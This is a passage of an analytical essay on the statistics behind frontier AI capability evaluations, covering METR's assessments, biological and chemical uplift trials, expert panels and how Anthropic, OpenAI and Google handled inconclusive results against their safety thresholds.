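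| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Mainly one task | A questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks |

METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and called its assessment preliminary. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on past trends, and used three tests to complement them. In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition in AI research and development, and LMCA tests conceptual reasoning. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

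The finding on Mythos 5.2 depends even more on one item. METR (2026) based it primarily on strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on what Anthropic disclosed. (Mythos 5.2 beat Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards.) The speedrun is an optimisation task, like those in RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 shows that a model can improve much more on such tasks than on other long tasks. METR limited its conclusion to verifiable tasks, but the speedrun can show only that the new model is better at the speedrun. Any broader conclusion depends on the information from Anthropic.

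#### Do 212 benchmarks make up for three tests?

Scores on 212 benchmarks, probably covering many thousands of questions, would be good evidence about general ability. If a model had made a sudden leap, it would be surprising if none of the 212 showed it. A composite index measures general ability in one number, and a point well above the previous trend would be a reason to investigate.

What the benchmarks can't do is measure the difference between general ability and the ability to run a research project for weeks. The calculation resembles the one for repeated attempts:

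variance of the estimate = variance of the gap between general ability and long research + (variance between benchmarks)/(number of benchmarks)

More benchmarks reduce only the second term, the benchmark noise. Suppose evaluators use an index to predict the length of research project a model can manage. The gap has a standard deviation of one doubling of length, and the noise in each benchmark has a standard deviation of three doublings. Ten benchmarks would then predict the length to within a factor of about 6.5. With 212 benchmarks the factor would be 4.0, and with an unlimited number it would still be 3.9. These standard deviations are invented, and a developer can learn the real size of the gap only by testing several models on long projects, which are the tasks that evaluations lack.

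An index also gives no absolute level by itself. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite, can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, but that this makes it harder to interpret. Scores can show that one model is more capable than another, but not whether either can replace a researcher.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence that the gap is large. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR-style time horizons at 80% success and compared them with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projected horizon for the leading models of 1 September was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's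 data.

These ratios do not show that METR's measurements were wrong by a factor of 33, because the long horizons are Naam's conversions and some of the work that staff give a model may be impossible or depend on context it lacks. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that horizons vary greatly between fields. Still, a conversion that can be this far off is a poor basis for judging how close a model is to a threshold defined by real research. Here the error would make models look more dangerous than they are, but it would understate the danger in a field where models did better on real work than on benchmarks.

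The debugging evaluation is closer to real research, and its strength is that it tests work Anthropic's engineers do. But debugging is only one part of research. A model that could not debug well would probably struggle to run a project alone, so a failure would be reassuring. A model that passed might still lack the planning and judgement a project needs, because the evaluation doesn't test them.

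#### Evidence from inside the company

Internal use is the best substitute. Researchers give a model real work, including projects longer and messier than any in a test suite, and notice failures that automated scoring would miss. Anthropic's criterion of doubled progress also measures the outcome of concern directly. If research at a company isn't speeding up much, its models probably aren't yet doing the work of large teams there, whatever their benchmark scores.

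This is hard to measure. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information than the earlier reviews. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

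Applying the same share to METR's whole range, on a multiplicative scale, gives a factor between 1.2 and 2.4. That range includes Anthropic's criterion of a sustained factor of 2, so the evidence for October is insufficient, as it was with five successes in six browser tasks. METR's range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval. The assessment describes October, so it doesn't overturn the September verdict on Mythos 5.1.

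Outside readers also can't tell whether the estimate rests on three projects or 300, or whether the same few researchers supplied most of the observations. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

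Internal evidence can therefore make up for missing long tasks, but only if the developer counts it as carefully as test results. For each project they give a model, staff could record its expected length, whether the model finished without help, and who judged the result. If a model had failed to complete any of 29 separate projects of a week or more, the developer could say with 95% confidence that its success rate on such work was below 10%. The developer could publish this count without revealing what the projects were.

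The main risk is selection bias. People give a model the work they expect it to manage and step in when the work starts to go wrong, so neither the successes nor the failures are a fair sample. Choosing some projects at random and agreeing beforehand when a person may intervene would largely solve this. This would take researchers' time, but much less than the 18,600 hours needed to time people on 29 month-long tasks.

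## When the sample is people: uplift trials and expert panels

The tests described so far mostly measure what a model can do by itself, but OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 concern how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), uplift usually means a change in human capability that results from access to AI.

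The sampling unit is a person, or a team if people work in teams. Two people with the same model can get very different results, because one asks better questions or notices more of its mistakes. Collecting more answers from the same people doesn't enlarge the sample, just as running a model more times on the same test items doesn't add items.

A trial also samples scenarios. If everyone has to plan the recovery of one particular virus, the model may happen to be unusually helpful with that virus. Most trials therefore have two small samples at once:

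variance of the estimated uplift = variance between people × (1/people with the model + 1/people without it) + (variance of the uplift between scenarios)/(number of scenarios)

Suppose people's scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the true uplift varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Design | People in total | 95% margin for the average uplift |
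|---|---|---|
| 10 per arm, one scenario | 20 | ±26 points |
| 140 per arm, one scenario | 280 | ±20 points |
| 20 per arm, spread over ten scenarios | 40 | ±14 points |

Forty people spread over ten scenarios would give a better estimate of uplift than 280 people working on one. This comparison uses invented standard deviations for the variation between people and between scenarios, and a trial with one scenario can't estimate the latter. Researchers still tend to use only one or two scenarios, because each needs its own materials, its own marking scheme, and experts who know the subject well enough to grade the results.

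### The early trials

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the public trials up to 2025. In 2024 the RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan biological attacks, with four to six teams in each condition. Teams with an AI model scored 0.94 times as high as teams without one. OpenAI tested 100 people, 25 per condition, on research tasks for creating a biological threat, and those with the model scored 1.15 times as high as those without it. Neither difference was significant.

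Anthropic's 2025 trial had eight to ten people in each group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as well as the control group, a statistically significant difference. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as well, which was not significant. A 70% improvement would be concerning if real, and with groups this small, the lack of significance is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

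### 153 novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial that CSIS cites is the largest of novices doing practical biology. It is much more informative, though still less informative than its size suggests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, while the other half could use only the internet.

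The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), and five of 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people succeeded. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

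Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up a non-significant result with an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and claim safety only if the data exclude an effect of that size. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect that would matter. The laboratory trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase in the completion rate but not a doubling, so whether the evidence is sufficient depends on which of the two a developer needs to rule out.

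The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of people with the models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis added after seeing the results, the team estimated that the models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate relies on partial pooling across five tasks in one laboratory, so applying it to a "typical task" is an extrapolation.

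### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure without a model, and evaluators want to know whether a model raises this to 15%. The earlier formula for comparing two rates, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detection, gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² = 137

Each arm therefore needs about 140 people, or about 160 with Fisher's exact test. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detection, which requires about 230 people per arm.

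With ten people per arm, Fisher's test would detect this tripling less than 1% of the time. Even the laboratory trial would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Running that trial with 140 people per arm would take nearly 44,000 hours of participants' time, or more than 20 years of one person's work.

These numbers are for one type of user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different user groups and levels of expertise, since a lone novice, an organised group and an insider lack different things. Testing three such groups would require about 840 people in total.

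Trials that use graded scores need fewer people than trials with pass-or-fail outcomes. A trial needs about 16 people per arm to detect a difference of one standard deviation, and about 63 to detect half a standard deviation. Small trials that grade written plans can therefore find large effects, although a plan that scores higher may still not work.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used 57 people and eight benchmarks, an unusually wide range of tasks. But ten people without science backgrounds did the work on six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 typically did one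 task each on the remaining two benchmarks.

The models available were similar to those in the laboratory trial, so the results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. Answering a question about an experiment is much closer to what a chatbot does than keeping cells alive is. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

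Amazon ran the largest trial by number of people, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group had the model from the start, one never had it, and one wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

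Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain. Each domain had a single scenario, with a fixed weapon, target and budget, so the finding of no material uplift in biology applies to one biological attack. They also set a strict rule for material uplift, requiring an improvement to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and to cover at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. In the chemical domain, the comparison of 45 people with 92 could reliably detect a difference as small as half a standard deviation on one measure. Correcting for, say, 20 measures would raise that minimum to 0.7 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and advise publishing results both with and without correction.

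### Anthropic's trials

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

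People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls the improvement over the internet-only group significant. With groups of 12 and 6, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations, so the uplift on this virus was probably large.

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. But an average can hide one person's success. If one of the twelve had written a flawless protocol and the others had averaged 4.7 failures, the overall average would still have been 4.3. The best protocol had two critical failures, so none of the twelve protocols would have worked. That puts a one-sided upper bound of 22% on the share of such biologists who would write a workable protocol for this virus with the model's help. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, which had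 three to five critical failures each.

In the second trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The result would have been notable if graders had judged even one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, which is a better rule than an average. No plan met this standard, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of such plans. Because all ten biologists had the model, the trial relied on graders and comparison with earlier trials to judge how much it helped.

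For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the ten individuals with five teams of three. None produced a plan free of critical gaps. Although 15 people took part, the sample size is five, so the upper bound on the rate of such plans is 45%. A separate trial on new chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and Anthropic reported "significant uplift". A standard rank test compares each chemist in one group with each in the other, which makes 21 pairs. The result would be significant at the two-sided 5% level only if the chemist with the model scored higher in at least 20 of them.

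The table compares the trials. A dash marks an interval that is missing or does not apply.

| Trial | People per arm | Scenarios or tasks | Outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 4 to 6 teams | Attack planning | 0.94 times the control score | – |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25 | Research tasks | 1.15 times the control score | – |
| Laboratory novices | 77 with models, 76 without | 5 tasks in one workflow | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
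| Computer-based biology | 10 in both conditions, 47 in one or the other | 8 benchmarks | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Amazon's attack plans | 35 to 49 in each of three groups per domain | 1 scenario in each of four domains | Material uplift in one domain | – |
| Virus protocol, Mythos Preview | 12, with 10 on an older model and 6 on the internet | 1 virus | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the older model | – |
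| Biological scenario, Mythos Preview | 10, no control | 1 planning exercise | No plan both credible and highly uplifted | – |
| Chemical agents, Mythos 5 | 7 with the model, 3 without | 1 planning exercise | "Significant uplift" | – |

### The expert panel for Mythos 5.1

CB-2 is harder to test with a trial because it concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, and few exist. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means the model helped about as much as consulting a knowledgeable specialist would, and a 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

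Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of chemists who would rate it like a specialist runs from 9% to 99%. The disagreement is also hard to interpret, because each expert worked on a scenario with the model and rated the result. A low score could come from the expert's standards, the scenario or how the expert used the model.

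Biology experts gave a median score of 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. The median would still be 2 if nearly half the experts had given a 4, so the top scores need separate attention. Under Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, is a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

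How reassuring this is depends on the size of the panel. Suppose a third of all suitable experts would give a model a 4. A panel of 12 would meet Anthropic's rule 61% of the time, but a panel of three chemists, judged alone, would meet it only 4% of the time, because all three would have to give a 4.

### Five teams and no clear difference

Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group also ran a tabletop exercise in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI models. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. All five teams used the model and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. If general microbiologists with a model can match plant disease experts, the model may be replacing scarce expertise.

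The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, though specialists kept a small advantage.

Five teams can't show that the two groups are equal. There are only ten ways to choose which two of five ranked teams are the specialist ones, so even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, the p-value would have been 0.10, or 0.20 in a two-sided test. No ranking of the five teams could have been significant at the 5% level, so a non-significant result was certain before the exercise began.

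The 95% interval for the gap between a group of two teams and a group of three extends about 2.9 between-team standard deviations either side of the estimate, so an observed gap near zero is compatible with a very large advantage for either specialists or generalists. To show that the true gap is smaller than half a standard deviation, evaluators would need about 70 teams of each kind. More graders would make the scores for these five plans more reliable but would not increase the number of teams.

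The previous model's results show how unstable such rankings are. In the Mythos 5 exercise, three specialist and three generalist teams did the same task, and two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability. But if team type made no difference, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists were slightly ahead again. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at replacing specialists, and chance is enough to explain the change.

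Neither exercise included teams without the model, so neither can show that specialists would have won without it. Seven of the nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That is useful evidence of the model's value, but it doesn't show who benefited more.

Small samples can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in these exercises, whereas in uplift trials they can make it look safer. Both errors occur when evaluators treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". In a trial, they wrongly conclude that people perform the same with the model as without it. In the tabletop exercise, they wrongly conclude that generalists perform the same as specialists.

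### What a panel can explain

An outside review in September 2026 agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the judgement depended too heavily on subjective evaluations by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. The reviewers wanted more experts, new automated tests and an independent assessment. Anthropic had arranged an independent assessment for autonomy but had not reported one for chemical and biological risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, makes a similar complaint, calling the CB-2 and autonomy evaluations "largely vibe checks". It attributes the move away from formal tests to models reaching the top of them.

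The criticism of the numbers is right, but experts can explain why a model fails, which a pass rate doesn't show. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and guessed at doses and yields. It kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, and it reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, and others carried them forward. This last finding bears directly on CB-2, because the model doesn't replace a specialist if users need one to catch its mistakes.

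A small panel is also good at finding common weaknesses. If a weakness appears in half of all sessions, five experts working separately have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. When several of them describe the same problem independently, it is probably real.

Panels are much worse at ruling out strengths that only a few experts can draw out. Suppose one expert in ten could get world-leading insights from the model. A panel of three would include no such expert 73% of the time, and a panel of 12 would include none 28% of the time. A well-funded team could try several people and keep the one who got the most from the model, so these rare experts matter more than the typical one.

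The weaknesses may also be partly due to the version the experts tested, which was generally the earlier snapshot without safety training. Anthropic suspects the flaws are somewhat worse in that snapshot than in the released model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Better prompting and tools fixed some of the problems, but not the lack of new ideas.

Adding more experts would narrow the uncertainty only slowly. If none of ten chemists gave a 4, the upper bound on the share of chemists who would give one would be 26%, compared with 63% for three. An independent reviewer with the full session records could add more for less effort, by checking whether the same failures occurred across experts and scenarios and whether a more skilful user could have avoided them. Anthropic could also have the experts repeat the sessions in which the model failed, this time using the released version,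 to test directly whether Anthropic's reasons for ruling out CB-2 still apply.

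## What developers have done when the evidence was inconclusive

Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that their tests did not settle what a model could do in biology. When the doubt concerned the lower of their biology thresholds, both companies treated the model as dangerous and added safeguards. Anthropic has also admitted uncertainty about its higher threshold, but there it concluded that its models fall short.

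### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft that it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The evidence at the time included the small trial in which people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group. The announcement includes no test results, sample sizes or breakdown by category.

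Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic described its decision to apply these protections to Opus 4 as voluntary, which the policy allowed because it let the company "err on the side of caution". But under the policy's wording, Anthropic had little choice once it could not show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold.

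Anthropic's main practical reason for activating the protections was that it wanted to develop, test and refine them before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, but the company expected its next models to be more likely to meet the threshold.

The central safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic aimed them at long, end-to-end weapons work rather than single facts that anyone can look up, and paid outsiders to find ways around them. It expected the classifiers to raise computing costs moderately and to block some requests wrongly. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the parameters that an attacker would need to run a stolen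 copy. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights.

At the same time, Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protection. It also said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than a year later, Anthropic still finds it hard to say whether its much stronger models pass the corresponding threshold, and the protections remain.

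### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the model as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had "chosen to take a precautionary approach", although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

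The evidence was mixed. On 350 virology questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but scored below the median expert. SecureBio also gave it ten very hard questions that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio used only ten questions from each of two other sets, on human pathogens and molecular biology. A change in the product during testing seems to have lowered the agent's scores on both.

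OpenAI calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem. Unusually, it warned that this method "can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets" because it doesn't fully account for differences between problems. OpenAI did not apply this warning to any particular category.

OpenAI classified the model as High because earlier models were already "on the cusp" and it believed that a series of improvements, each of which might look minor, could together take a model across the threshold. This is a good argument when samples are small. If a pass rate rises from 20% to 50% in three steps of ten percentage points, then by the earlier formula evaluators need about 291 items per model to detect the first step but only 36 to detect the whole change. A developer who waited for a significant difference between one model and the next could therefore miss all three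 steps.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. The protections included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review.

In the same card, OpenAI gives a firmer verdict on cyber attack, placing the agent "below our High capability threshold". On the harder of two simulated networks, no model succeeded unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each set-up, but all on one network. The agent also performed about as well as o3 on more than 100 hacking challenges. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so the new verdict depends partly on the old one being right. In biology, by contrast, the earlier models were close to the threshold, and a small improvement was enough to change the classification.

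The precautionary classification soon became routine. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 the following month, and by 2026 it treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in biology. Doubt about Astra's cyber capability led instead to more testing, which settled the question within a month.

### Anthropic puts less weight on thresholds

Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because its evaluations had often been inconclusive. Under the earlier policy, crossing a capability threshold triggered a set of safeguards. After more than two years, Anthropic had found these capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

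Anthropic gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

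Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence that a model might have reached one is a weak argument for collective action. Anthropic also said it made the change because governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and because a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that higher thresholds require. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

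The new policy keeps the thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it considers its models and safeguards together. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under this policy, Anthropic said it would place less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". It must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it may go into less detail when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for deciding on safeguards, since the answer would change little, but it also gives the company less reason to resolve the uncertainty or publish the small samples behind it.

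The burden of proof has also moved, at least for automated AI research. The 2025 policy required stronger protections unless Anthropic had shown that a model was well below a threshold. The current policy counts the automated-research threshold as met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. Under this wording, an inconclusive result leaves the threshold unmet.

#### A change in the definition of CB-2

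Anthropic also changed what its higher biology threshold, CB-2, means. In April, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, simply because they made such teams more productive. It preferred to interpret the threshold as requiring a much larger change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and Mythos Preview fell short of that.

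By June the threshold required a model to replace the specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy. It is harder to meet in one respect, because a model must now replace rare expertise rather than just be helpful, and easier in another, because the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 in their consequences, not far worse. The April verdict depended on which reading Anthropic chose, so adding test items could not have settled it.

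### Mythos 5 and 5.1: two thresholds, two responses

Anthropic expressed the most doubt about CB-2 when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success, and might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas".

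That last admission is the closest Anthropic came to stating uncertainty about particular categories. The threshold covers the whole process from design to dissemination, so a model that can replace experts in a few areas does not necessarily meet it. But such a model could still be enough help for a team that lacks only one kind of specialist.

Anthropic added safeguards despite its negative verdict. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had new classifiers that restricted frontier biology research and, in Anthropic's own apps, passed blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. Vetted researchers could apply for fuller access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had favoured broad coverage over precision in order to launch sooner, and the classifiers blocked much harmless work. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut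 the blocks by about 85%. Anthropic still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

In September, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the lower threshold. It treated the model as having the capability because it had already "conservatively" done so with less capable ones. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model "does not cross" CB-2. Anthropic kept the expanded biology safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version, because of the model's advanced biology capabilities.

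Anthropic based the CB-2 verdict on the weaknesses that the expert testers had found, which it considered disqualifying. Besides the errors in scaling and dosage, the model sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it had cited correctly. It also produced plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. Anthropic gave no interval for the expert ratings or the five-team exercise, although both mattered more to the verdict than the virology test, for which it did give one.

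The CB-2 verdict made little practical difference for users of the public model. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and Fable 5.1 already restricts a wider set. Anthropic would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy proposals with governments.

The verdict matters more for protection against theft. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, but it does not promise to meet this standard alone. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards.

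Anthropic reached the same CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong biology safeguards on the public version and vetted access to the other. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give warning before a series of modest improvements became dangerous. OpenAI had used much the same argument to classify ChatGPT agent as High.

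### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, which are its equivalent of capability thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks but not the critical level, and Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

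An alert lets a developer act on inconclusive evidence without claiming that a model is dangerous, but it still requires enough tasks. If Google had only six tasks in a category and set the alert at one success, it would flag 98% of models with a true pass rate of 50%, but also 74% of models with a rate of 20%. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if each one kept a model off the market. They are easier to accept when an alert leads only to more testing and earlier work on safeguards.

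### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is relevant to how developers should report this uncertainty. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations whose results are reproducible and hold outside the test setting. Developers who follow it must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and include a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments.

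NIST's draft AI 800-2, from early 2026, is narrower than the code and covers automated benchmark tests of language models. It asks evaluators to quantify the statistical uncertainty in their results and to limit their claims accordingly. It is more direct than the code about error bars, but less direct about what a developer should do when it is uncertain. Neither document sets a minimum number of items for each category.

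A developer could follow both the code and the NIST draft and still publish one interval for a whole benchmark. Outsiders may see little of what the code requires, because developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary. The NIST draft would also have done little to improve the reporting behind the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1, since that verdict relied mainly on people rather than automated benchmarks.

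### Why doubt led to different verdicts

The table sets out the decisions for which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the most detail.

| Decision | Verdict in the developer's words | Safeguards | Uncertainty about particular categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ASL-3 (May 2025) | "not yet determined" | New classifiers and over 100 security controls | None in the announcement |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology (July 2025) | No "definitive evidence" | Refusals, monitoring and expert review | Only a general warning about very small datasets |
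| ChatGPT agent, High in cyber (July 2025) | "below our High capability threshold" | None required by this threshold | The same general warning |
| Mythos 5, CB-2 (June 2026) | "a much less clear and obvious judgment" | New limits on frontier biology in the public version | Might replace experts "in a few areas" |
| Mythos 5.1, CB-1 (September 2026) | "conservatively" treated as present | Classifiers, access controls and protection of the weights | An interval for the virology test |
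| Mythos 5.1, CB-2 (September 2026) | "does not cross" | The same limits on frontier biology | None for the expert ratings or the team exercise |

The simplest explanation is that the evidence was different. Models had passed most of the quick tests relevant to the lower biology thresholds, so developers had little evidence left to argue that the models were safe. At CB-2, experts had found specific failures that would hinder a weapons project, and outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold. A developer can reasonably be unsure about one threshold and fairly confident about a higher one.

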